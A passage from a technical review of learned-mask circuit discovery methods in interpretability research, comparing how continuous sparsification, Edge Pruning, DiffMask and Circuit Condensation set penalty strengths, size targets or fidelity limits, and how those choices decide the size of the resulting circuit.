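The margin loss is zero when the correct answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) exceeds the wrong answer's by at least a set amount. Below that amount, the loss grows as the gap shrinks.

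Haider and colleagues normalize the penalty at each scale to run from 0 to 1, so that the neurons don't outweigh everything else just because there are more of them. If each scale has equal weight, one of the 144 heads counts as much as 256 of the 36,864 neurons in the MLPs' first layers. That ratio may be sensible, but it is a further choice about what makes a circuit small, and readers can't infer it from λ alone.

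Training runs for 500 epochs on 150 to 200 prompts. Haider and colleagues picked λ for each task and model from a few preliminary runs, and ended up with values between 0.7 and 0.95. After training, they keep every component whose gate is more likely than not to be open, and drop any head or neuron inside a block that the mask has removed. The results on GPT-2 small were:

| | IOI | Gender pronoun | Greater-than |
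|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads removed | 76.4% | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| MLP blocks removed | 50.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| First-layer MLP neurons removed | 73.6% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| KL (nats) | 0.466 | 0.337 | 0.048 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.2% |

The circuits are small and accurate, but their KL differs almost tenfold between tasks. The IOI circuit is slightly more accurate than the one Haider and colleagues obtained with Edge Pruning, a method that masks connections, but its KL is nearly three times that circuit's 0.169. The margin loss may contribute to the higher KL, since it rewards a wide gap between the two names whether or not the full model has one.

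The paper defines a circuit as the smallest subgraph whose task loss stays within a tolerance ε of the full model's, but training never uses ε. The paper gives the range λ came from but not the standard the preliminary runs had to meet. A second table, on a follow-up experiment, lists an IOI circuit of almost the same size with a KL of 0.644 instead of 0.466. A different λ or a different run could explain the difference.

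Two further checks are more reassuring. Five runs from different random starting masks on Llama-3.2-1B kept very similar sets of heads. Haider and colleagues also swept λ and found that performance held up to λ = 0.975 on GPT-2 and about 0.85 on Llama-3.2-1B, then fell sharply. For each model, the limit was fairly similar across tasks.

### Hardening the mask on a schedule

Continuous sparsification builds the end of training into the mask itself. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, give each component a trainable number s and define its mask value as

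$$m = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta s), \qquad \beta_t = (\beta_T)^{t/T}$$

where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. β starts at 1, which gives a soft mask, and grows exponentially to a preset final value, by which point the sigmoid is almost a step function. With a final β of 200, a component at s = 0.05 has a mask value of 0.51 at the start, 0.67 halfway through and 0.99995 at the end. One at s = −0.05 goes from 0.49 to 0.33 to 0.00005. Unlike hard-concrete gates, the method involves no random draws, and rounding at the end changes almost nothing.

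Savarese and colleagues developed continuous sparsification to prune networks while training their weights. *Break It Down* (2023) applied it to frozen models, raising β, the factor that makes the mask's sigmoid steeper, after every epoch. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) did the same over 90 epochs, with a final β of 200.

A researcher can't sensibly stop such a run early, because the mask is still soft, or extend it much, because a large β makes the gradient vanish for any component that isn't very close to s = 0. Savarese and colleagues reset β to 1 between rounds of pruning for this reason. The vanishing gradient also makes the loss level off at the end, whether or not the mask contains the right components. A longer search requires starting again with a slower schedule. The schedule doesn't determine the circuit's size. Savarese and colleagues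 acknowledge that their method has no explicit control over sparsity, so researchers have to control it through λ.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from a research training programme, uses this method on a much larger model than GPT-2. The components it masks are the latents of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features. Only a few features are active at once, and each ideally stands for one concept. The report uses four autoencoders placed about ten layers apart and trains a separate mask for each word position in the prompt template. Removed latents take their average value at that position. The loss falls as the circuit's logit difference between the right and wrong answers approaches the full model's.

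One of the resulting circuits recovers 95% of the full model's logit difference with fewer than 20 latents. On a task where Gemma must predict whether looking up a key in a Python dictionary causes an error, the circuit relies on latents that detect repeated words. The researchers correctly predicted that the model would answer incorrectly when a name appeared in the dictionary as a value but not as a key. This result is better evidence for the circuit than a faithfulness score because it confirmed a prediction about the full model on a new kind of prompt.

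They also trained ten masks with different penalty strengths and found them nested, with latents in the smaller circuits nearly always appearing in the larger ones too. Where this holds, the choice of λ matters much less, because setting it too high leaves out lower-ranked latents but doesn't produce a different explanation. It is unclear how general this nesting is. Runs that share their prompts, starting values and schedule can agree for reasons unrelated to the model's mechanism, and the report doesn't give the schedule or the number of steps.

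### Why λ does not carry over

Reusing one λ across problems would save a lot of work. The results from Cao and colleagues suggest that a λ suited to one task may not suit another, while those from Haider and colleagues are more encouraging. This may be because Haider and colleagues tested short prompts that all require predicting one next token, whereas Cao and colleagues tested quite different problems, such as labelling parts of speech and spotting names, which are scored differently.

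The published limits on λ, 0.975 for GPT-2 and 0.85 for Llama-3.2-1B, are further apart than they look because λ also shrinks the rest of the loss. The effective weights are 0.975/0.025 = 39 for GPT-2 and 0.85/0.15 = 5.7 for Llama-3.2-1B, a sevenfold difference. The rescaled penalty also divides this weight among the model's heads, 144 in GPT-2 and 512 in Llama-3.2-1B, so the limit per head is about 25 times as high for GPT-2. A researcher could not have transferred λ from one model to the other, whether the penalty summed the mask values or averaged them.

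The loss matters as well. One way to compare methods is to work out the penalty for a mask with every component selected:

| Method | Loss apart from the penalty | Penalty with everything selected (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* | error on labels | 1 to 125 |
| Davies and colleagues | logit differences | 49 |
| *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* | KL plus margin loss | 2.3 to 19 |
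| *IBCircuit* | KL | unlimited |

Even these totals aren't on a common scale. The Gemma report and Davies and colleagues measure their losses in logits, which can differ by several units between two answers, while a KL on the same prompts might be a few tenths of a nat. Adding a margin loss to the KL also makes the same λ weaker relative to the rest of the loss whenever the margin isn't met. A reported λ is useful for repeating an experiment exactly, but using the same value in a different experiment is close to guessing.

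### Whether the fixed number of steps is enough

Haider and colleagues describe λ as their method's single hyperparameter, but the number of epochs, the learning rate and the margin are hyperparameters too. If a run ends too soon, a strong penalty can look like a weaker one.

A fixed number of steps is probably enough to remove components that the task plainly doesn't need. Most of these papers use the Adam optimiser, whose step size depends little on the size of the gradient, so a useless component's gate closes at about the same speed whether λ is large or small. On IOI, Haider and colleagues train for about 3,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.03, which can move a gate's trainable number by up to about 100, though a change of about 5 is enough to close most gates.

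Components near break-even are slower to settle. The gradients of the KL and the penalty nearly cancel for them, so the direction of each step depends on which prompts are in the batch, and their mask values can drift back and forth for a long time. These are also the components whose inclusion λ is supposed to determine. In the invented run described earlier, they are why a limit of 2,000 steps would give a circuit of 50 components and a limit of 3,000 would give one of 30.

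Training for too long also risks overfitting, since a mask with 55,465 parameters can fit 200 prompts too closely over 500 epochs. The 95.8% accuracy on 1,000 separate test prompts suggests that any overfitting did little harm on IOI, at least to accuracy.

The direct test is to double the number of steps at the same λ and compare the surviving components and the loss. Continuous sparsification requires a new run with a schedule twice as long. Haider and colleagues report that their method takes under six minutes on GPT-2 small, so repeating a sweep of ten penalty strengths with twice as many steps would take about two hours.

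## Setting the circuit's size in advance: Edge Pruning

A researcher who sets λ learns the circuit's size only when training ends. With Edge Pruning, the researcher instead sets a target size, and training adjusts the penalty to push the mask towards it. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to masks over the connections between components.

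The idea comes from model compression. Wang, Wohlwend and Lei (2019), in *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models*, found that the same λ could produce very different model sizes after slight changes to the learning rate or the pruning schedule. They needed models of a particular size, so they made the size a constraint.

### Masks on connections

Every component of GPT-2 reads the sum of what earlier components have written. The connection, or edge, from component j to component i is j's contribution to the sum that i reads. Edge Pruning gives each edge its own mask value z, and component i computes

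$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} \big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big]\Big)$$

where y_j is the output of j on the original prompt and ỹ_j its output on a corrupted one. Cutting an edge hides j from i but leaves j visible to every other component. Attention heads have separate incoming edges for their queries, keys and values, which brings GPT-2 small to about 32,500 edges, against 144 heads. The method needs a lot of memory, because the network must store every earlier output separately instead of one running sum.

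The mask values are hard-concrete gates, and the loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus a term that controls sparsity. With edge masks alone, training tended to get stuck at low sparsities. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a second mask with one value per component. An edge stays in the circuit only if both its own mask and its source component's mask keep it, so switching off a component removes all its outgoing edges.

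### How the penalty follows the target

The sparsity term is a Lagrangian, a standard device for turning a constraint into part of a loss. With s for the mask's current sparsity and t for the target, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \lambda_1 (t-s) + \lambda_2 (t-s)^2$$

Gradient descent on the whole loss updates the mask, while gradient ascent updates the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂. With a learning rate η, a plain ascent step adds η(t − s) to λ₁ and η(t − s)² to λ₂. So λ₁ increases when the mask is too dense and decreases when it is too sparse, while λ₂ never decreases.

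Suppose that t is 0.50, s is 0.40, λ₁ is 8, λ₂ is 1 and η is 0.8. The step raises λ₁ to 8.08 and λ₂ to 1.008. Raising s now lowers the term at a rate of λ₁ + 2λ₂(t − s), or about 8.28 per unit of sparsity. With 32,500 edges, the penalty for keeping each one is about 0.000255 nats. If removing an edge would add only 0.00025 nats to the KL, that increase is smaller than the penalty, so the edge's mask value moves down.

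Suppose the mask overshoots to s = 0.55. The next step lowers λ₁ to 8.04 and the penalty to 0.000244 nats per edge. The same edge is now barely worth keeping, so its mask value moves back up. Edges that contribute less than 0.000244 nats continue towards zero even though the mask is already too sparse. The penalty would change sign only once λ₁ dropped to about 0.1, which would take some 200 steps at this rate.

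Bhaskar and colleagues say λ₁ is meant to cause overshooting, which keeps the sparsity from trailing the target by a constant amount throughout the run. Their multipliers probably move faster than those in this example because they use the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients, so a multiplier can change by about 0.8 per step even when the gap is small.

The Lagrangian thus acts as a λ that is adjusted throughout training. If a run settles at its target, the final penalty per edge means the same as a fixed λ. Readers could use that penalty to see how sharply the KL was rising at the chosen size, but Bhaskar and colleagues don't report it.

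### Warm-up, step count and rounding

The target sparsity starts at 0 and rises linearly to its final value over the first 2,500 steps of a 3,000-step run on GPT-2 small. Removing edges gradually gives the mask time to adapt. *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models* had already used a similar linear schedule.

The multipliers must change quickly enough for sparsity to follow the scheduled target. *The Heuristic Core* (2024), which prunes pretrained language models with the same kind of Lagrangian, reports that when the multipliers' learning rate was too low, sparsity stayed below 0.00001 until the target had reached about 0.15. It then jumped past the target, which greatly reduced performance. The paper also uses a longer warm-up for higher targets, with 9,000 steps for a target of 50% and 10,000 for 70%.

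In Edge Pruning, the final target t is often set above 1, although no mask can remove more than all of its edges. Runs usually end slightly below t, and Bhaskar and colleagues found that an unreachable target pushes the mask to higher sparsities. With t = 1.1, the gap between the target and the actual sparsity is at least 0.1 at the end of the warm-up and can never close, so both multipliers keep rising for as long as training continues. More steps would presumably give a smaller circuit. In these runs, the circuit's size depends on both the target and the step count, so the limit of 3,000 steps is part of the stopping criterion.

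After training, Bhaskar and colleagues round each mask value to 0 or 1. They use the average mask value as the share of entries to keep, then search for the threshold that keeps exactly this share. The threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8. This method preserves the size that training reached, which a fixed threshold of 0.5 might not. They evaluate the mask every 64 steps but always report the last one, even if an earlier one was better.

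### Results on GPT-2 small

The paper compares Edge Pruning with two methods that don't train a mask. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. On IOI with 30 sentence templates, all three methods produced circuits of about 96.6% sparsity, or roughly 1,100 edges:

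| Training prompts | ACDC: KL, time | EAP: KL, time | Edge Pruning: KL, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.92, 5.2 hours | 3.47, 21 seconds | 0.25, 46 minutes |
| 400 | 0.88, 11.3 hours | 3.66, 43 seconds | 0.22, 49 minutes |
| 100,000 | not run | 3.78, 3.4 hours | 0.20, 51 minutes |

Because the circuits are the same size, their KL values are comparable, and Edge Pruning did clearly better. Its circuit at 98.8% sparsity was also as faithful as ACDC's at 96.8%, which had about 2.65 times as many edges. Edge Pruning also had a large advantage on the greater-than task. On gender pronouns and single-template IOI, the methods were close at lower sparsities, and Edge Pruning was slightly better at higher ones.

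The running time is nearly constant because Edge Pruning trains for 3,000 steps whatever the dataset size. At 32 prompts per step, that covers 96,000 prompts, which is almost one pass through the largest dataset and 480 passes through the smallest. *PAHQ* (2025), which presents a faster version of ACDC, objects that the timings therefore don't show how long Edge Pruning would take to converge on more data. This is a fair point about speed, but *PAHQ*'s own reruns of Edge Pruning support the faithfulness results. After 3,000 steps, they gave KLs of 0.23, 0.27 and 0.19 for the three dataset sizes, compared with 0.83 for *PAHQ*'s method.

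The reruns also suggest that 3,000 steps may be too few. With 200 prompts, the KL was 3.56 after 400 steps, 2.38 after 800, 0.46 after 1,600 and 0.23 after 3,000, so the last increase still halved it. *PAHQ* gives neither the warm-up length nor the sparsity for the shorter runs, and a warm-up that was too short could explain some of the difference.

Bhaskar and colleagues also repeated the training with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks. The circuits' size and KL hardly varied, but their edges did. For two circuits from the same task, the shared edges made up 50% to 70% of all the edges in the two combined. If the circuits are the same size, roughly a fifth to a third of the edges in each are missing from the other. Setting the size in advance therefore makes it reproducible, but the choice of edges still depends partly on the seed.

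### Two programs with known circuits

Nobody knows the correct circuit for a trained language model, so Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on two models built by Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights. One model's program computes the proportion of x's seen so far, and the other's reverses a list. Edge Pruning with zero ablation recovered both circuits perfectly.

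This shows that the optimiser can find the right edges when the settings suit the problem, but it is much weaker evidence about how to choose a size. The edge target was 0.92 with 720 steps for the first program, and 1.02 with 6,000 steps for the second. The second run was longer because it was easy to regularise too little or too much on that program. Someone who knows the true circuit can recognise either failure and adjust the settings, but the true circuit in an ordinary language model is unknown.

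### Two circuits in CodeLlama-13B

The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model that has 3.87 million edges and is about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Bhaskar and colleagues trained one circuit on prompts containing an instruction and another on prompts containing three worked examples, to see whether the model solves the task the same way in both cases.

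| | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The two circuits leave out 99.97% and 99.96% of the model's millions of edges and lose less than three points of accuracy on their own prompts. These accuracies somewhat overstate how closely the instruction circuit matches the full model, because the two give the same answer on only 90% of prompts. If both always answer True or False, the circuit changes about 6.4% of the answers from right to wrong and about 3.6% from wrong to right.

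Both runs had an edge target of 1.2 and lasted 6,000 steps, with 5,500 of warm-up, yet one circuit has 41% more edges than the other. Training therefore determined their sizes. A reachable target would have to be very precise at this scale, since 0.01 percentage points of sparsity correspond to 387 edges.

The 653 shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit, and Bhaskar and colleagues infer that a common mechanism explains much of the behaviour in both settings. This seems right, because the overlap is far above chance and each circuit also works fairly well on the other's prompts. It is harder to say how much the mechanisms differ. The shared edges are 35% of the two circuits' combined set of edges, compared with 50% to 70% for two seeds on the same task in GPT-2. Without a second seed for each prompt style in CodeLlama, we cannot separate the effect of the prompt from the randomness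 of training.

### Where the targets come from

None of the targets in the paper is an estimate of the circuit's true size. For GPT-2, Bhaskar and colleagues varied the edge target up to 1.1 to plot KL divergence against sparsity, and used what they call representative sparsities for the timing and seed experiments. They give no specific reason for using a target of 1.2 with CodeLlama.

Edge Pruning also has a second target, for the share of components (nodes) to switch off. On GPT-2 this was about 0.7 for every task, based on a few pilot runs, and it stayed largely fixed while the edge target varied. In the main text, the Lagrangian applies only to edges, but the appendix lists node targets and a learning rate for node multipliers. The appendix is probably right about the code, because Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) mention in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that they disabled a separate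 node term when they used the code. Two circuits with the same number of edges could therefore have had different targets for the number of components.

A preset size is a good basis for comparing methods, as the IOI table shows. It is a weaker basis for claiming to have found the circuit for a behaviour, because the KL is whatever remains once the mask has reached that size. One of the gender pronoun circuits in the paper has a sparsity of 99.79%, which is about 70 edges. Its KL is 0.49 and its accuracy 55%, little better than guessing between "he" and "she". Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that it performs poorly and say they show it because denser circuits are too large to draw. Nothing in the stopping rule would have warned them. (A constraint on the KL would have, at the price of leaving the size open.)

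A target that is too low causes the opposite problem. The Lagrangian penalises any departure from t, so if λ₁ becomes negative, training favours keeping edges the task doesn't need. But Bhaskar and colleagues aim for a sparsity of *at least* a given level, which would allow a smaller circuit if it were equally faithful.

### Training at many targets

The usual remedy is to train at many targets and look at how the KL changes with size. Zhang and colleagues did this on IOI with 22 targets between 0.2 and 1.1 and three seeds, for a total of 66 runs. For each seed, they kept the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the full model's average preference for the correct name over the wrong one, measured on validation prompts. The three circuits have 256, 268 and 268 edges. Their similar sizes suggest the procedure is stable, but the 85% requirement now determines the size.

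Bhaskar and colleagues report that a typical GPT-2 run takes 45 minutes, so 66 runs would take about 50 GPU-hours, which is feasible for most research groups. Each CodeLlama circuit took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs, or 1,120 GPU-hours, so ten targets for one prompt style would take 11,200. That is more than twice the roughly 5,000 GPU-hours that Bhaskar and colleagues estimate for their whole project.

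A single run would not be enough to get the curve, even though the target passes through every lower sparsity during the warm-up. With a final target of 1, the target rises 2.6 percentage points between evaluations 64 steps apart, so it can skip from 97% to 99.6%. The mask would also have no time to settle at any of these sizes. A much slower warm-up with more frequent checkpoints could help, but it would lose some of the advantage over separate runs.

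### Later versions and newer methods

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly reduced the computation Edge Pruning needs or changed its rounding. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) first uses EAP to discard edges with low scores and then trains masks on the rest, as Bhaskar and colleagues had suggested. The first stage adds another threshold, which can discard edges that matter only in combination if it is too strict. The second stage still takes a preset sparsity.

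*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* shortens the search by removing components before edges. On IOI, pruning the edges among the remaining components raised the share of edges removed from 93.4% to 97.1%, while the KL divergence fell from 0.644 to 0.626. On gender pronouns, the share rose from 95.2% to 98.8% and the KL divergence from 0.351 to 0.371. Removing these edges barely changed faithfulness because many had become unnecessary.

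*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) changes the rounding by searching for a threshold that brings the final sparsity close to 98%. This gives better control over the reported size, but it can undo some of the training. If a mask had settled at 97%, rounding it to 98% would remove a third of its remaining edges without letting the others adjust. In model compression, *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps a preset sparsity but proposes an alternative to the random gates. All of these changes leave the choice of target to the researcher.

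Edge Pruning still compares well with newer methods on circuit size. When Zhang and colleagues applied their 85% rule to EAP-IG, an improved form of attribution patching, the smallest circuit that passed had 6,498 edges, about 25 times as many as Edge Pruning needed. Part of that gap may come from the sizes they tried, which seem to have been widely spaced, since 6,498 is exactly a fifth of GPT-2's edges.

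The larger EAP-IG circuit reproduces GPT-2's errors more often than the Edge Pruning circuits do. When removed edges took their values from other prompts, it gave the same wrong name as GPT-2 on 51.4% of the prompts GPT-2 gets wrong, compared with 17.6% for the Edge Pruning circuits. On prompts GPT-2 gets right, the circuits matched its answer 97.8% and 93.7% of the time, respectively. GPT-2 makes fewer than one error per 100 prompts on this task, so a mask can fail to reproduce most of the errors with little effect on its average score. A researcher who wants to explain the errors would need a larger circuit than the 85% rule selects, or a different requirement.

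Edge Pruning may no longer be the most accurate way to learn edge masks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) says that methods which optimise all edges together tend to beat heuristic ones, and that DiscoGP, which can prune edges and weights jointly, reports the best results. This summary of published claims doesn't establish how DiscoGP and Edge Pruning would compare at the same circuit size, on the same prompts and with the same ablation.

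## Setting a limit on lost fidelity: DiffMask and Circuit Condensation

Edge Pruning fixes a circuit's size and accepts whatever KL divergence results. Another approach is to limit how far the masked model may depart from the full model, then look for the smallest mask within that limit. This matches the usual idea of a circuit as the smallest set of components that still reproduces a behaviour. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull et al., 2020) trained masks this way on BERT with a method called DiffMask.

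### The smallest mask within a limit

DiffMask looks for the words in an input that BERT needs, or for the hidden states it needs, which are the vectors BERT computes for each word at each layer. A small extra network reads the hidden states and predicts a mask with one hard-concrete gate per word. The method replaces the masked words with a trained vector, runs BERT again, and compares the new output ŷ with the original output y. Every sentence gets its own mask, whereas a circuit is one mask for a whole task, but the limit works the same way in both cases. (*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) trains similar gates on the connections of graph neural networks.)

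The problem DiffMask tries to solve is

$$\min \sum_{x} \text{size}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(y\,\|\,\hat{y}) \le m \ \text{ for every input } x$$

where size(x) is the number of positions the mask keeps, D is the KL divergence, and m is the limit, which the paper calls the margin. De Cao and colleagues handle this condition with a Lagrangian, as Edge Pruning later did:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min\ \sum_{x} \big[\text{size}(x) + \lambda\,(D(y\,\|\,\hat{y}) - m)\big]$$

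In its simplest form, with a learning rate η and D averaged over the batch, the gradient ascent step for λ is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(D - m)\big)$$

so λ rises while the divergence is over the limit and falls when it is under. This λ multiplies the divergence instead of the size, which makes 1/λ the largest increase in KL worth accepting to remove one more position.

Suppose m is 0.5, λ is 10 and η is 0.1, the learning rate in the paper. Removing a word is worthwhile if it adds less than 0.1 nats to the KL. If the average KL is 0.8, the step raises λ to 10.03, which makes removing words slightly less worthwhile. If the average KL is 0.3, λ falls to 9.98. A run that settles will normally end with a KL close to the limit, because there is a gain from removing more words while the KL is below it.

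In the earlier invented run, a limit of 0.10 selects the mask with 80 components. Of the six checkpoints, it has the lowest loss when λ is between 1,200 and 1,750. A researcher using a fixed penalty would have to find this range by trial and error, whereas the ascent steps move λ towards it during training.

The limit determines where on the trade-off curve the mask should end up, but not when training stops. DiffMask trains for a fixed 100 epochs on sentiment classification and for one to four epochs on question answering.

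### How much the margins allow

The margins are 0.5 nats for sentiment classification and 1 nat for question answering. The paper treats the margin as a hyperparameter and doesn't derive either value.

Both limits are loose. If BERT were certain of its answer, a KL of 0.5 would let the masked model's probability for that answer fall to 61%, and a KL of 1 would let it fall to 37%. If BERT gave one answer 90% and another 10%, a KL of 0.5 would let the 90% fall to about 43%, which changes the top answer.

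A limit could instead guarantee that the answer stays the same. If the full model gives its top answer a probability of p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the lowest KL at which they can draw level is

$$p_1 \ln\frac{2p_1}{p_1+p_2} + p_2 \ln\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

The formula gives the earlier figure of 0.37 nats for probabilities of 90% and 10%, but only 0.02 for 60% and 40%. A single margin strict enough to protect the close decisions is therefore far stricter than necessary for the easy ones. A researcher who cares only about the top answer could solve this by setting each input's limit just below the formula's value for that input.

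DiffMask's masks did better than the margins required. Masking 46.3% of the input words raised BERT's F1 score on sentiment from 37.9% to 38.3%, and masking 67.6% of the hidden states raised it to 38.9%. F1 compares the output with the correct labels, so some answers could have changed without affecting it. On question answering, BERT usually kept its original answer more than 90% of the time, even when the mask removed over 95% of the words.

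### A limit on the average

The original problem applies the limit to every input, but the Lagrangian has one λ for all of them, so λ stops rising once the average divergence is within the limit. For example, if nine prompts have a KL of 0.1 and a tenth has a KL of 4, the average is 0.49. This satisfies a margin of 0.5, even though the masked model's output on the tenth prompt is almost unrelated to the full model's.

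Published circuits have bad prompts of this kind. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) computed the KL between model and circuit for many pairs of original and corrupted prompts. For the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues and a circuit that completes Python docstrings, the worst pairs were more than five standard deviations above the mean. A greater-than circuit did much better. Such outliers are less surprising here than in a normal distribution, because KL can't go below zero and often has a long upper tail. Still, a stopping rule based on the mean would miss these prompts.

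The paper suggests judging circuits by high percentiles of the KL, or by its maximum. Either could also serve as the limit. A percentile seems more sensible, because with a maximum, one mislabelled or badly formed prompt could force the circuit to keep hundreds of extra components. Another option is to set a separate limit and multiplier for each prompt template, which would at least prevent good results on easy templates from offsetting failure on a hard one.

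### When the smallest mask is too small

Meeting the limit exactly can also give a misleading explanation. De Cao and colleagues trained a small network to read a sequence of digits and decide whether, for example, it contains more 8s than 1s. The network solves this almost perfectly and must count both digits to do so. But an exact search for the smallest set of digits that preserves its answer on one sequence keeps a single 8, which is enough to produce the answer "more 8s" but doesn't explain how the network reached it.

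DiffMask avoids this by training one mask predictor on all the sequences. The predictor's only input is the hidden states up to a given layer, so it can remove a digit only if the network has already computed enough to show that the digit is unnecessary. After the layer that compares each digit with the question, DiffMask keeps all the 8s and 1s and drops everything else. Its scores for the hidden states have a divergence of 0.00 from the known correct scores, compared with 0.27 for the exact search.

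When De Cao and colleagues instead trained a mask for a single sentence, the mask removed every hidden state at every layer. The vector that replaces removed states is also trained, so it could learn to produce that sentence's output, and a mask that keeps nothing would then satisfy any limit on lost fidelity.

Circuit masks are less prone to this problem because each mask is used for many prompts and the replacement values are normally untrained. The prompts need different answers, however, because if the answer were always "Mary", mean ablation could supply it without any circuit.

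### A later version that limits size instead

*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) puts the limit back on the mask's size. It studies an LSTM, an older type of language model, with 1,300 hidden units. The mask selects units to overwrite with trained values in order to change a prediction, for instance from a singular verb to a plural one. Training minimises the ratio of the original word's probability to the desired word's, subject to a limit α on the number of selected units. The KL divergence from the original model, averaged over all word positions, becomes an ordinary penalty with a weight of 1.

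They wanted the output to change at one position, so they couldn't limit the divergence there. The KL term is meant to discourage side effects elsewhere.

Overwriting about 5 units at a single position changed the verb's number 88.8% of the time, and overwriting 5.7 changed a pronoun's gender 95.8% of the time. De Cao and colleagues report that the KL term made little difference to accuracy or to the number of units. It reduced side effects in one case, when they overwrote the units at every position to change the verb's number. The KL was 0.208 without the term and 0.075 with it, at nearly the same accuracy.

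The masks used far fewer units than the limit allowed. In the one comparison that gives α, it is 0.02, which allows 26 of the 1,300 units, but the masks used 4.3 on average. One possible reason is that training limits the *expected* number of open gates, and 1,300 nearly closed gates, each with a 1% chance of being open, already add 13 to that number.

The paper also caps the expected number of gates strictly between 0 and 1 during training. This second constraint is meant to limit how much the result changes after training, when the paper sets gates with an expected value above 0.5 to 1 and all the others to 0.

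### Constraints or penalties

*Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* argues generally for using constraints instead of tuned penalties. It constrains density, the share of gates that are open, rather than lost fidelity, so its method is closer to Edge Pruning than to DiffMask. Unlike in Edge Pruning, its multiplier can't go below zero, so it never pushes a network to be denser.

The earlier argument that a density is easier to interpret than a penalty strength is weaker for a limit on KL, because what 0.5 nats allows depends on the prompt, as the margins in DiffMask show. Constraints are also easier to combine than penalties. The paper trains an image classifier with 48 density limits, one for each pruned layer, and tuning 48 penalty strengths by hand would be impractical.

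The paper's strongest argument is that some results are out of reach for *any* penalty strength. An invented example with three circuits on the trade-off curve shows why:

| Components kept | KL (nats) | KL + λ × size, λ = 0.001 | KL + λ × size, λ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | **0.12** | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | **0.18** |

The 60-component circuit beats the 100-component one only if λ is above 0.0025, and beats the 20-component one only if λ is below 0.0005, so no λ selects it. As λ increases, the best circuit changes from 100 components to 20 at λ = 0.0015. A limit of 0.13 on the KL selects the 60-component circuit directly.

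This happens wherever the trade-off curve bulges outwards, meaning that each removal raises the KL less as the circuit shrinks. Components that work only as a group could produce such a curve. Removing the first few breaks the mechanism and raises the KL a lot, after which removing the rest barely raises it further. *Position* notes that varying the penalty can recover every optimal trade-off when the problem is convex, which rules out such bulges, but that deep learning problems are rarely convex. Choosing a subset of components is also a non-convex problem.

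The missed circuits may not be valuable. In the example, the 60-component circuit has three times as many components as the smallest one, and its KL is only 0.02 lower. Many researchers would prefer the smaller circuit unless they had a good reason to set the limit at exactly 0.13.

*Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* reports a similar jump in a network it 
studied. As the penalty increased over several orders of magnitude, the density stayed above 80%, then dropped below 40%. Training with constraints reached the densities in between. These results confirm that penalties are hard to tune, but the jump doesn't prove that the trade-off curve bulges, because a weak penalty might also be too slow to close the gates before training ends.

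Multipliers don't fully solve the problem either, because training still minimises a weighted sum at every step. With a KL limit of 0.13 in the example, a perfect optimiser would switch back and forth between 100 components and 20 as λ moved past the break-even point. The paper acknowledges that there may be no stable solution and that training may oscillate. In its experiments, the oscillations quickly died down near the target, presumably because real optimisers move in small steps. For circuits, saving the smallest mask that has met the limit on held-out prompts would be safer than reporting the final one.

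Multipliers also tend to overshoot, as in Edge Pruning, because λ falls only slowly once the limit is met. In one of the paper's runs, with a density target of 30%, this pushed the network well below the target. To prevent this, the paper resets λ to zero whenever the constraint holds. With a KL limit, a slow decline in λ would instead leave the circuit larger than necessary.

### Circuit Condensation

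*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) replaces the multiplier with a pass-or-fail test. The method removes connections in rounds and undoes any round that exceeds the limit on lost fidelity. It doesn't train its mask by gradient descent, but the same test could serve as a stopping criterion for a learned mask.

It also changes the model. Each round trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen network, so that the remaining connections can take over work from the removed ones. The stated problem is to minimise the number of connections subject to two limits:

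- Accuracy on the task must be no more than 5 percentage points below the full model's.
- The adapter must not raise perplexity on other text by more than 5%. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

KL divergence is the training loss for the adapter but isn't part of either limit. Each round has four steps:

1. **Rank.** Score every remaining connection with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method described earlier.
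2. **Cut.** Remove the lowest-scoring 30%. Removed connections carry values from a corrupted prompt.
3. **Heal.** Train the adapter for up to 500 steps to minimise the KL from the original model's output to the masked model's.
4. **Accept or restore.** Keep the result only if it passes the tests below. Otherwise, restore the previous mask and adapter and try a smaller cut.

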